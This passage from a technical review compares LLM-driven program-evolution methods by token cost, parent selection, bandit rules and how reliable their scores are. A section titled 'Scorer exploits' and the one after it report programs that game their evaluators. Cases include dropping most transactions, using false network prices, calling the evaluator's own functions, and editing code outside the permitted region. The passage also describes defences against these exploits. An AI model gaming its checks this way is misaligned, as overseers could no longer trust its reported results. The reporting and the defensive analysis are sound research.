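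Independent refinement and FlashEvolve beat independent sampling by 133 and 116 points. ShinkaEvolve did not beat it, and the 24-point difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling is well within the noise, since three runs per method can resolve differences of about 61 points. A rebuilt OpenEvolve, which Xu and colleagues tested separately, scored about 200 points below both independent refinement and FlashEvolve. Refinement provided feedback using fewer tokens. Each program took about 1.8 times as many tokens as an independent sample with independent refinement and about 2.3 times as many with FlashEvolve, compared with 3.6 times with ShinkaEvolve.

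Token prices only partly explain ShinkaEvolve's weak result. With twice the budget, it tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve had tested with the normal budget, and still scored 108 points lower in a separate set of runs. Each of its new programs improved the result less than FlashEvolve's did.

Starting later attempts from the best program did not clearly help either. In a test with five runs per method, it scored 41 points higher than fresh starts, too small a gap to be sure of a real difference. The gain came from revising programs, and the starting point of each series of revisions did not seem to matter much.

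FlashEvolve's lead over independent sampling is less certain than it appears from the averages. Ten of the 40 problems had been used to develop FlashEvolve. It led by 260 points on those ten and by 67 on the other 30, where the lead could be due to chance. Its leads over sampling on a second benchmark and on ten newer contests were also too small to distinguish from noise. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement beat sampling by 78 points, while with Gemini 3 Flash all the methods scored similarly.

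Comparing the methods at equal tokens also gave sampling a slight advantage in this study, because sampling cost more per token. On a subset of ten problems, FlashEvolve cost about $4.40 per problem and sampling cost $6.10, so a comparison at equal dollar cost would have widened FlashEvolve's lead.

### Why the answer depends on the task

A simple model explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that a good program needs m separate improvements over an ordinary one, and that the model makes any given improvement with probability q per attempt. An independent sample has to contain all m at once, which happens with probability q^m, so sampling needs about 1/q^m programs. A hill climber can make the improvements one at a time and needs about m/q. If each of its proposals costs r times as much as a sample, hill climbing is cheaper when

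r < 1 / (m × q^(m − 1))

The table uses q = 0.1 and r = 5.7.

| Improvements needed | Independent samples | Hill-climbing proposals | Cost of the proposals, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 57 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 114 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 171 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 228 |

Sampling costs much less than hill climbing when one improvement is enough, about the same when two are needed, and much more when three or more are needed. A lower r, as in refinement with short prompts, reduces the number of improvements at which the two methods cost the same.

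The model assumes that every improvement raises the score by itself. If two changes help only together, a hill climber may never keep the first one. The model also assumes that all paths lead to a good program, although some are dead ends.

The Heilbronn problem behaves like a task that takes many successive improvements to solve well. The IBM researchers found that editing a good program kept producing gains there, while on their other four tasks a fresh sample was almost as good. Gupta et al. and Gideoni et al. also saw some of their clearest gains from iterative search on this problem.

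Circle packing seems to have a shorter path because a program can do most of the improving itself. The best program that Hill Sampling found tries 128 starting arrangements and improves each with a standard numerical optimiser. A model that knows this approach can write most of the program in one reply. The many small steps towards a good packing then happen inside the evaluator and use no tokens.

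The number of rounds needed also depends on the model, since an improvement that one model makes in its first attempt may take another several rounds. This may be one reason evolution gained so little on the cloud problem with GPT-5 mini and so much with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If so, plain sampling will be enough for more of today's benchmarks as models improve, but harder problems will still need iteration.

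A second factor is how often the model proposes the right kind of algorithm. Case studies in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) suggest that each task has one family of very good algorithms, and that models propose this family much more often on some tasks than on others. If models rarely propose it, a search needs many separate starts to find it, because editing a program from another family mostly produces better programs of that same family. Once a start has found the right family, further edits can refine it. This would explain why Xu and colleagues did well with refinement that restarts repeatedly.

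Nobody can yet tell in advance which kind of task a new problem is. Evolution may still do better after sampling stops improving, as it did on circle packing, where sampling levelled off 4% behind. When evaluations are fast, though, trying both methods is cheap. At the IBM study's rates of token use, 1,000 independent samples would use about 5 million tokens, as would one OpenEvolve run of 200 proposals. Together they would cost between $1.50 and $6 at the DeepSeek prices given earlier. A hill climber with short prompts would cost less than OpenEvolve.

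## How can a search get more from each query?

A search gets more from each query if the query starts from a better parent, goes to a better model, asks for a more useful piece of code or contains more helpful information. Researchers have tried all of these, and some also train the model on the search's own results. Leaving constants to a numerical tuner can also save queries. Some reported savings are very large, but they often look smaller when the comparison includes longer prompts, extra calls and training.

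### Choosing parents, programs and models

ShinkaEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's overall design, with islands, inspiration programs and edits to a parent program. Lange and colleagues aimed to make it work with hundreds of programs instead of thousands. They changed how the software chooses a parent, decides whether to evaluate a new program, and selects which model to query.

The weight of program i in the choice of parent is

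w_i = s_i × h_i, with s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (F_i − m))) and h_i = 1 / (1 + N_i)

Here F_i is the program's score, m is the median score on its island, and N_i is the number of children it already has. The probability of choosing a program is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. If the median is 2.50 and λ is 10, the value used for circle packing, a program that scores 2.60 has s = 0.73 and one at the median has s = 0.50. If the better program has three children, its weight falls to 0.18, so a program at the median with no children is almost three times as likely to be the next parent.

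In this form the rule depends on the scale of the scores. On the Heilbronn problem, with a median of 0.03, programs that score 0.03 and 0.04 get s values of 0.500 and 0.525. The choice would depend almost entirely on the number of children, unless the user rescales the scores or raises λ.

After the model has written a program, ShinkaEvolve checks whether it is a near-copy. A separate model turns the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The software compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity,

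cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity to any program on the island is above 0.95, a small language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the search discards the program without evaluating it.

This check saves evaluations but no queries, because the model has already written the program. Suppose a share f of all proposals are near-copies. Each new program then costs (c_q + c_e) / (1 − f) if the search evaluates everything, and c_q / (1 − f) + c_e if a perfect filter removes the near-copies first. The difference is c_e × f / (1 − f). If a fifth of the proposals are near-copies, the filter saves a quarter of an evaluation per new program, minus the cost of the embeddings and judgements. An evaluation costs very little on circle packing, so most of the benefit there must come from keeping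 near-copies out of the population, where they would become parents and fill later prompts.

The third change concerns the choice of model. For circle packing, ShinkaEvolve could use five models, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Sonnet 4. It chooses among them with a bandit rule, which learns from experience which option pays. The rule is a version of UCB1, which in its standard form picks the model j with the highest value of

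(average reward of j) + √(2 × ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of queries so far and n_j is the number that went to model j. The second term is large for models that the search has rarely tried. For a program with score r, the reward is

exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1

where b is the parent's score or the starting program's score, whichever is higher. A program that is worse than its parent earns nothing. A gain of 1 earns 1.7 and a gain of 2 earns 6.4, so the rule favours models that occasionally make a large improvement. The reward leaves out the price of the query, so an expensive model that is only slightly better than a cheap one can still receive most of the queries.

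Lange and colleagues tested the three changes on circle packing:

- Always editing the best program gave fast progress at first and then stalled, while the weighted choice kept improving.
- The similarity filter helped substantially, and the extra judgement by a language model added little.
- The bandit rule did better than GPT-5 nano alone and slightly better than a random choice among the models.

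These tests cover a single problem. On other problems, Beck et al. and Gupta et al. found no reliable advantage for elaborate parent selection over hill climbing.

The main reported saving comes from ShinkaEvolve, which set a new circle packing record with 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. But Lange and colleagues took the other systems' scores from published results instead of running those systems with ShinkaEvolve's prompt, which included expert hints. ShinkaEvolve also made more than 150 queries, because it could retry invalid edits, ask for novelty judgements, and request a summary of recent programs every ten proposals.

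The evaluator in that run also allowed numerical errors of up to a millionth. Shrinking each radius by a hundred-millionth repaired the packing. But Lange and colleagues needed more programs to reach nearly the same score when they repeated the search with AlphaEvolve's exact checker.

### More runs or longer runs

A user with a fixed budget can also choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Oved and colleagues measured the effect of this choice with OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They applied the expected-best formula from the previous section to the logs of 40 runs of 200 iterations for each strategy and task, and calculated the expected best score for every combination of k runs and t iterations. They needed no new runs, because the first 60 iterations of a long run can be used as a 60-iteration run.

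The table shows the best combinations on two of the five tasks, written as runs × iterations.

| Task | Strategy | Best split of about 800 proposals | Best split of up to 8,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data between clouds | EvoX | 6 × 134 | 40 × 134 |
| | OpenEvolve | 5 × 162 | 40 × 158 |
| | AdaEvolve | 7 × 114 | 40 × 83 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | EvoX | 4 × 196 | 32 × 60 |
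| | OpenEvolve | 36 × 22 | 32 × 171 |
| | AdaEvolve | 7 × 115 | 40 × 136 |

The last column shows where the search stopped improving. Adding runs or iterations can't lower the expected best score, so using all 8,000 proposals is never worse than using fewer. An entry such as 40 × 83 means that the last 117 iterations of each run did not raise the best score.

The column for 800 proposals shows a trade-off between the number of runs and their length. On the scheduling task, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 very short ones, but the split hardly mattered, because a single full-length run of either strategy already came within 0.1% of the best score from 40 runs. On the cloud task, where scores varied more, all three strategies did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 iterations. A few medium-length runs therefore seem a better default than one long run.

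The number of runs also affects which strategy looks best. The table gives the expected score of one run, followed by the best score from 40 runs. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data between clouds (score × 1,000) | 1.19, 1.82 | 1.33, 1.52 | 1.50, 1.59 |
| Heilbronn triangle (score × 100) | 2.955, 3.523 | 2.931, 3.388 | 3.039, 3.498 |
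| Circle packing | 2.6141, 2.6360 | 2.5472, 2.6234 | 2.6137, 2.6358 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 26.254, 26.256 | 26.240, 26.256 | 26.285, 26.788 |

On the cloud task, the best of 40 EvoX runs scored 53% higher than the average run, while AdaEvolve's best run scored 6% higher than its average. This is why EvoX ranks last by average score but first by best score. The leader also changes on the Heilbronn problem, but the margins are much smaller. The table leaves out the fifth task, scheduling transactions, because its evaluator accepted incomplete schedules, which distorts the ranking.

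One lucky run can decide the comparison at 40 runs, so the data are weak evidence that EvoX would win again with 40 new runs. They are much better evidence that a ranking based on one run is unreliable. Oved and colleagues also resampled the runs 2,000 times and checked how often a smaller budget produced a different ranking from the full budget. Adding runs made the ranking steadily more reliable, while adding iterations corrected it only late in the runs.

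The budget is measured in proposals. Measuring it in tokens would favour shorter runs, because prompts tend to grow during a run. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best split, and finding it by this method took 8,000 proposals per strategy and task, ten times the smaller budget in the table.

### Pricing each step

ShinkaEvolve's bandit rule gives two models the same credit for the same improvement, even if one query costs six times as much as the other. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* introduces a method called CostAda that takes the price into account. Like the other systems, it keeps several populations. After each step, it credits the population that it used with

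u = [(1 − ρ) × g + ρ × d] / [1 + w × ln(1 + c)]

Here ρ is the share of the budget left. The gain g is the relative improvement on the best score of the whole search, and d is the relative improvement on the best score within that population. The cost c is the price of the step divided by a typical price. The weight w equals 1 − ρ but never falls below a fixed minimum.

Early in the search, ρ is close to 1, and a population gets credit for improving on its own best program. Near the end, it gets credit only for improving on the best program overall, and the penalty for expensive steps is stronger.

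Suppose half the budget is left and two steps each improve both best scores by 0.03, one at the typical price and the other at six times that price. The cheaper step receives 0.022 in credit and the more expensive one 0.015. The logarithm keeps the more expensive step's credit at about two thirds of the cheaper one's, whereas a pure gain-per-cost rule would reduce it to one sixth.

CostAda then chooses the next population with a bandit rule like ShinkaEvolve's. It scores each population by adding a running average of past gains, adjusted for cost, to a bonus for populations it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the budget runs out. CostAda can also pay for a separate query that suggests new tactics, but only when progress has stalled or recent spending has achieved little, and only if the budget also covers testing the suggestions.

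A theoretical result supports the idea. Suppose there are K populations and every step brings the same improvement, but a step costs κ times as much in all populations except one. For any rule that ignores prices, there is an arrangement in which it achieves on average at most about

1/K + 1/κ

of the possible improvement. With five populations and κ = 5, this is 40%. A rule that tries every population once and then picks by gain per cost gets close to 100% if the budget is large. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the cheap population stays cheap. In one real example, prices varied four- to sixfold from step to step within a run.

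In the experiments, each run had a budget of $1 with the model GLM-5 or $5 with GPT-5.4. CostAda had the best average final score in all 16 combinations of eight problems and two models. In 13 of them, it matched the better of its two competitors, AdaEvolve and EvoX, with half the money or less. Comparing by money instead of iterations mattered because the cost per iteration differed between methods. On a signal processing problem, $1 paid for 53 iterations of AdaEvolve, 60 of CostAda and 80 of EvoX.

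Each average covers only three runs. On circle packing with GLM-5, CostAda averaged 2.631 and EvoX 2.572, but the standard deviation of EvoX's runs was 0.075, so the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. CostAda's consistent lead across 16 combinations is much better evidence than any single result. However, the study did not compare CostAda with hill climbing or independent sampling, which often do as well as more elaborate systems. The budget also excludes the cost of running the evaluator, so when evaluation is the main expense, CostAda would reduce only the smaller part of the total cost.

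### Evolving a more useful part

Another way to save queries is to have the model write a more important component. *G-LNS* (Zhao, Wang and Zeng, 2026) does this for large neighbourhood search, which repeatedly removes part of a solution and rebuilds it. The model writes both the "destroy" and "repair" operators. For the travelling salesman problem, the first might remove 20% of the cities from a tour, and the second would put them back in better positions.

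A destroy operator and a repair operator have to work well together, so G-LNS scores them in pairs. It keeps five of each kind. Each round has 1,000 steps, and each step destroys and repairs a solution with one pair. Both operators earn 1.5 points if the step produces the best solution so far, 1.2 if it improves the current solution, 0.8 if the search accepts a worse solution, and 0.1 otherwise. G-LNS adds the points to each operator's total and to the pair's total. At the end of the round it deletes the two worst operators of each kind and asks the model for replacements. Sometimes it asks for a new pair based on the two operators that worked best together. The 1,000 steps test up to 25 pairs, so evaluating each operator takes little compute.

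Zhao and colleagues limited G-LNS to 200 rounds, compared with the 1,000 that they say other methods typically use. They conclude that it needs far fewer tokens, but the main text gives no token counts. A round can also take several queries. If G-LNS refills all four empty places every time, 200 rounds produce about 800 operators, and some need several attempts because the software regenerates operators that fail a preliminary test. If the other methods write one heuristic per round, the saving in queries could be small or zero.

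On random 50-city problems, G-LNS produced tours 0.37% longer than optimal, compared with 5.65% for the same kind of search with standard operators and 14.73% for a heuristic from EoH. The comparison with EoH is uneven because its heuristic built each tour in one pass, while G-LNS had 500 steps to improve each of its tours. In the ReEvo experiments, EoH with guided local search was 0.34% above optimal on 200 cities. G-LNS was 1.31% above optimal on 200 cities, though on different instances. Much of G-LNS's advantage therefore comes from the surrounding algorithm, which people chose.

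### More informative prompts

Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search*, tested whether the model writes better code if it can see the program that will use it. A* is a standard method for finding a short sequence of moves to a goal. It always explores the position n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

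where g(n) is the number of moves so far and h(n) estimates how many are left. The model's task was to write h. The researchers started from EoH and added the code of A* to every prompt, together with the functions that generate moves and recognise the goal. Another version added a detailed description of the problem, and a third added both.

The experiments used two problems. The first is to sort goods in a small warehouse so that urgent items are not blocked. This problem dates from 2023, so the models' training data contains little about it. The second is a sliding puzzle on a 20 × 20 board, which is too large for the best existing estimates. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 27 billion, and GPT-4o.

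On the warehouse problem, adding the A* code improved both the median run and the best run with all three models, and adding both the code and the problem description gave the best results overall. On the puzzle, the code helped Qwen most, and the problem description did not help it. Qwen also produced the best puzzle heuristic, although GPT-4o is a larger model. That heuristic solved all ten training puzzles and seven of ten new ones, while two heuristics designed by people each solved five of the training puzzles and six of the new ones.

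Every version used 1,600 queries per run, so the experiment found better results for the same number of queries. In the warehouse runs, Qwen wrote good heuristics sooner when the prompt contained the A* code, which suggests that a shorter search might have been enough. But with the code alone, those runs then had trouble improving further.

The extra information makes each query longer. These are Qwen's average token counts per query, with the cost calculated from the invented prices in the first section ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens):

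| Problem and prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, EoH | 1,046 | 259 | 0.47 cents |
| Warehouse, with A* code | 1,642 | 178 | 0.51 cents |
| Warehouse, with both | 2,223 | 215 | 0.66 cents |
| Puzzle, EoH | 1,477 | 401 | 0.70 cents |
| Puzzle, with A* code | 2,245 | 387 | 0.84 cents |
| Puzzle, with both | 3,330 | 305 | 0.97 cents |

With both additions, the input more than doubled, but the cost rose by only about 40% because the replies became shorter. The A* code alone raised the cost by 8% on the warehouse problem and 20% on the puzzle. The added text is the same in every query, so the difference would be smaller with providers that charge less for stored input. Adding this text is one of the cheapest ways to get more from a query. A person has to do some work for each problem, but much of the A* code can be reused.

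### Training the model on search results

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. EvoTune trains the model on pairs of programs from the search, so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the higher-scoring one. CALM, a similar system, updates the model throughout the search.

*Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of such training. A good idea can get a low score because of a coding error or a badly chosen constant, and the model then learns to avoid the idea. In the paper's method, ATPO, the model writes four ideas for each prompt and four programs for each idea. An idea's score is a weighted average of its two best programs' scores. If the four programs score −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the idea's score lies between 0.6 and 0.7, while the plain average would be 0.25.

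ATPO then compares each idea with the other ideas from the same prompt, and each program with the other programs for the same idea. In both cases the training signal is

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

where R is the score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the model more likely to write text with a positive A and less likely to write text with a negative one.

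Zhang and colleagues added ATPO to FunSearch, EoH and OpenEvolve, using small Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each search evaluated 20,000 programs. The searches looked for rules that solve the travelling salesman problem by building a tour one city at a time, and the table shows how much longer these tours were, on average, than the reference solution.

| Search method | Model unchanged | Standard training | ATPO |
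|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 11.31% | 13.41% | 7.90% |
| EoH | 12.93% | 8.89% | 9.05% |
| OpenEvolve | 13.23% | 14.52% | 8.35% |

Across all problems and models, ATPO did better than the unchanged model in 14 of 15 cases, often by a small margin. Standard training did worse than the unchanged model in six of the 15. Each result is an average of three runs.

A study with more runs found smaller gains. Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, built on CALM and changed the reward. A program earns credit only if it enters the population, and earns more if the selection rules make it a likely parent. They ran seven searches for each method on four problems, with 2,000 replies per search from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

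Their method had the best average on three problems. On the travelling salesman problem, its tours were 0.5% shorter than with an untrained model, a small but reliable difference. On vehicle routing and bin packing, its advantage over the untrained model was larger but could be due to chance. On the fourth problem, collecting prizes along a route of limited length, the untrained model did best.

The compute for training belongs in the budget. The cost identity becomes

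C = Q × c_q + E × c_e + C_t

where C_t is the cost of updating the model. Neither study shows that training lowers this total. Zhang and colleagues state that they matched the number of evaluations and did not establish an advantage at equal time, tokens or chip hours.

At the DeepSeek prices given earlier, a search of 2,000 queries of the length that Bömer and colleagues measured for EoH on the warehouse problem would cost about 60 cents. If training takes one day on a chip that costs $2 an hour, it costs $48, so it would have to save roughly the cost of 77 such searches to pay for itself. The user could instead spend that money on more queries to a stronger model. Training is easier to justify when the evaluator is expensive, but these methods learn from thousands of scored programs, which are hard to obtain with an expensive evaluator.

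Reusing the trained model would spread the training compute over several searches. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with FunSearch and then used it, without further training, in new searches with 2,000 evaluations on the same kind of problem. The excess fell from 15.20% to 11.26% with EoH and from 14.84% to 13.02% with OpenEvolve. With FunSearch it fell from 10.21% to 9.82%, which is within the noise. They did not test whether the model also helps on a different problem, which would matter more because few users need to search for the same heuristic many times.

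### Savings in different units

The reported savings are hard to compare because each study uses its own unit and its own reference method.

| Method | Reported gain | Compared with | What the comparison holds equal | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 programs instead of thousands | Published results of other systems | Nothing | 1 main run |
| CostAda | Half the money or less in 13 of 16 cases | AdaEvolve and EvoX | Money spent on the model | 3 |
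| G-LNS | 200 rounds instead of 1,000 | EoH, ReEvo and others | The model | 3 |
| A* code in the prompt | Better heuristics | EoH | Queries | 5 or 10 |
| ATPO | Better heuristics | The same search without training | Evaluated programs | 3 |
| Yuan and colleagues' reward | Better heuristics on three of four problems | The same search without training | Model replies | 7 |

Most of these studies count proposals, queries or rounds, but their methods also change what each proposal costs. ShinkaEvolve adds judgements and summaries, the A* study lengthens the prompt, and ATPO adds training. Only CostAda compares methods on a fixed monetary budget, which excludes the cost of the evaluator.

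The other weakness is the small number of runs. A comparison needs about 16 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. With three runs per method, the difference must be at least 2.3 standard deviations for the same chance. A single comparison with three runs can therefore detect only very large savings, and a method that saves a fifth of the queries could easily look useless or twice as good as it is.

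## When can a high score be trusted?

A search returns the highest-scoring program out of hundreds or thousands, and that score is partly quality and partly error. The error can come from a loophole in the evaluator, luck in a noisy measurement, or training instances unlike the ones the program will meet later. Picking the highest score favours programs whose scores are greatly inflated by error as well as good programs. If one proposal in 1,000 exploits a loophole, a search of 8,000 proposals has a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least one exploit, and the search returns that exploit if it earns the top score.

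### Scorer exploits

In the transaction scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used, a program puts database transactions in an order that lets them all finish as early as possible. The evaluator uses three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is

10⁶ / (1 + finishing time)

EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, with a finishing time of 227 and a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload, left out the other 297, and scored 21,277. The evaluator checked that the scheduled transactions were in a valid order, but not whether any were missing. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973. This omission was harder to spot because the score looks like an ordinary 13% improvement over EvoX's.

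Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version. Three runs picked at random from the 40 would include at least one of those two only about 15% of the time, so a study with the usual three runs would probably have missed the flaw.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, IBM researchers re-ran the programs and counted their transactions. Before this audit, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling at equal tokens. Afterwards the ratio was 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04, so EvoX went from the weakest of the three on this task to slightly ahead of the other two.

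An exploit also spreads, because a program with the top score repeatedly becomes a parent. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. An audit after the search removes such programs from the results but cannot recover the queries spent on them.

The Cloudcast task, copying data between clouds, had a less visible flaw. The simulator took the price of each connection from the program's own plan instead of from the network description in the task, so a plan could deliver all the data and be charged only a fraction of the true cost. Re-running such a program reproduces the false score, so the researchers caught it only by comparing the plan's prices with the real network's. One of these programs had the highest score of all EvoX runs, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%.

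The table shows what the five evaluators accepted. The counts refer to the best program of each run.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Best programs affected | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | Schedules with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | Re-running the program and counting transactions |
| Copying data between clouds | Plans that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 | Re-running the program and checking what arrived |
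| Copying data between clouds | False prices | 2 of 113 | Comparing the plan with the real network |
| Scheduling requests to language models | Programs that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | The success rate in the logs |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | – |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | – |

These runs used GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same audit found no exploits in transaction scheduling, although the evaluator had the same flaw. An evaluator can therefore be flawed even when an audit with one model finds no exploits.

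*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes another exploit on Cloudcast. A program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the running software for the evaluator's own functions and tried to use them to score different plans and return the best one. The researchers found this by reading the code. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01 and the exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015. This filter would also discard a genuine program that scored that high.

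### Safer evaluators

Adding a missing check to the evaluator before the search starts avoids wasted queries. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which earlier tokens a language model keeps in its limited working memory. The evaluator did not check that a program kept the permitted number of tokens, and the search produced programs that took advantage of this. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and tested them again. Later in the project, a program raised its score by changing code outside the part marked for evolution. OpenEvolve does not enforce these markers when the model replies with a diff, and its default prompt does not mention them.

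Restricting what the model can edit helps if the software enforces it. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it replied with diffs. One program in the study had to balance the load among a language model's "experts", parts of the network that each process some of the input. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

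Another defence is to prevent programs from changing how they are scored. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time, and they may change any of the code. When the evaluator runs a program, it replaces the program's training data, validation data and error measure with its own.

These defences cover only loopholes that someone has thought of. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore have a second agent read the code of every program that passes evaluation, and a program it flags cannot become a parent. The second agent can also miss an exploit or reject a legitimate program.

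### Luck

An evaluator without loopholes can still pick the wrong program if its scores vary from one evaluation to the next. Suppose that all candidates are equally good and that each score has a random error with standard deviation e. The best of 16 scores is then 1.77e too high on average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2e too high. If the candidates' true quality also varies, with standard deviation s, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

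s² / (s² + e²)

When s and e are equal, half of the lead disappears in a new test. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a loop overestimates the score of the version it selects. Their loops evolve written instructions for a model instead of code. Each round produces four new versions of the instruction, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a fixed set of questions. They then tested the final instruction on 600 questions the loop had not used. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when it selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it selected on 256.

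Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not help. One rule chose the best version on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, but the final instructions were no better than with the simple rule. Using more questions for selection made the reported score more accurate on every task, but did not always improve the final instruction. It raised the final instruction's score by 6 to 11 points on a question-classification task and made no clear difference on mathematical word problems.

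High scores are especially unreliable for agent scaffolds, because evaluating them is noisy and expensive. Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling on the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's set. The searches scored each scaffold by running it three times on the 2024 questions. The scaffolds they chose scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions, where they also did worse than a plain majority vote over five or ten answers. Majority voting lost only about 5 points, so harder questions probably explain about half of the scaffolds' drop.

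Luck can explain the rest. As mentioned earlier, reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point takes over 20 times the usual three attempts. With three attempts, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. This estimate is rough because real scaffolds differ in quality. But when Gideoni and colleagues ran the chosen scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions was also lower than the searches had reported. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared as well.

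Gideoni and colleagues recommend evaluating in stages, where the search scores every scaffold a few times and then gives the best fifth many more attempts. With 50 scaffolds, giving each one ten attempts per question would take 500 passes through the questions. Giving all 50 three attempts and the best ten another ten takes 150 + 100 = 250 passes. AlphaEvolve also evaluates in stages, which saves computing time by dropping bad programs early. The stages that Gideoni and colleagues recommend save time too, and they also replace lucky scores with more reliable ones.

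Gideoni and colleagues also changed how they choose a winner. A scaffold that gets 12% of the questions right in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other averages 20.8%. That is higher than the average of a scaffold that always gets 20%, but the first scaffold loses to the second in 90% of runs. They therefore use the probability of dominance, which is the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. The two changes made the search reliable, but the scaffold found by independent sampling only did about as well as a majority vote of ten, which takes a few lines of code.

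### Narrow training instances

Even an exact, repeatable score can be a poor guide to performance on other instances. The travelling salesman heuristics in *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* came from searches on 64 random sets of 100 cities. On new random sets of 20 and 50 cities, every final heuristic from EoH and LLaMEA-HPO matched the optimum to three decimal places, so these tests could not distinguish good heuristics from excellent ones.

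The researchers then compared nine heuristics, three from LLaMEA-HPO and six from EoH, on standard instances from TSPLIB with up to about 6,000 cities. Most of the heuristics were statistically indistinguishable. On the three largest instances, all nine had exactly the same excess length, probably because time ran out before the evolved function could affect the tour. The researchers suspect that the training instances were too easy and that the searches overfitted to them.

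Bin packing gives a stronger example. *Beyond the Hype* compares five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit ranked first overall, FunSearch's rule built from a series of if-statements second, EoH's rule eighth, and FunSearch's rule for Weibull items last. On sequences like its training data, the Weibull rule had used about a sixth as many extra bins as best fit. Across the 12 datasets, it averaged 113% extra bins, compared with 5.85% for best fit.

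The researchers also retuned the constants in the evolved rules, using up to 5,000 evaluations per rule. This changed the average excess by less than 3% of its value, so the specialisation lies in the form of the rules rather than in their constants.

Liu and colleagues described EoH's generalisation as excellent, and it was on their own tests. Those tests covered 30 sequences with different lengths and bin sizes, but all the item sizes came from the same family. The ranking of rules also depends on the test suite. A second FunSearch rule ranked low on the 12 datasets but generalised best on another set of instances, whose item sizes resembled those in its training data.

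### Evolving a set of heuristics

If no single heuristic works well everywhere, a search can look for several that cover each other's weaknesses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, extended EoH in this way. For a set H of heuristics and m training instances, the search minimises

F(H) = (1/m) × Σ_i min over h in H of f_i(h)

where f_i(h) is the excess of heuristic h on instance i. Only the best heuristic on each instance counts.

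To choose ten survivors from 20 candidates, EoH-S first takes the heuristic with the best average. It then repeatedly adds the one that reduces F the most. Suppose that three heuristics have these excesses on three instances:

| Heuristic | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 |

Ordinary selection would keep A and B, giving F = (3 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3.7. EoH-S keeps A and C, giving F = (3 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2.3. This greedy method can miss the best set, but for ten heuristics it provably achieves at least 59% of the possible improvement over the best single one.

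EoH-S creates half of its new heuristics by taking the two parents whose scores differ most across the instances and prompting the model for a heuristic unlike either. It creates the other half by refining a single parent. In the experiments, each method had 2,000 evaluations and three runs with DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the average percentage excess over a reference solution. For sets of heuristics, the average uses the best result on each instance.

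| Test | EoH, best heuristic | EoH, ten best | ReEvo, ten best | EoH-S, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, 10,000 items, bins of 200 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Travelling salesman, TSPLIB | 18.4 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 9.3 |
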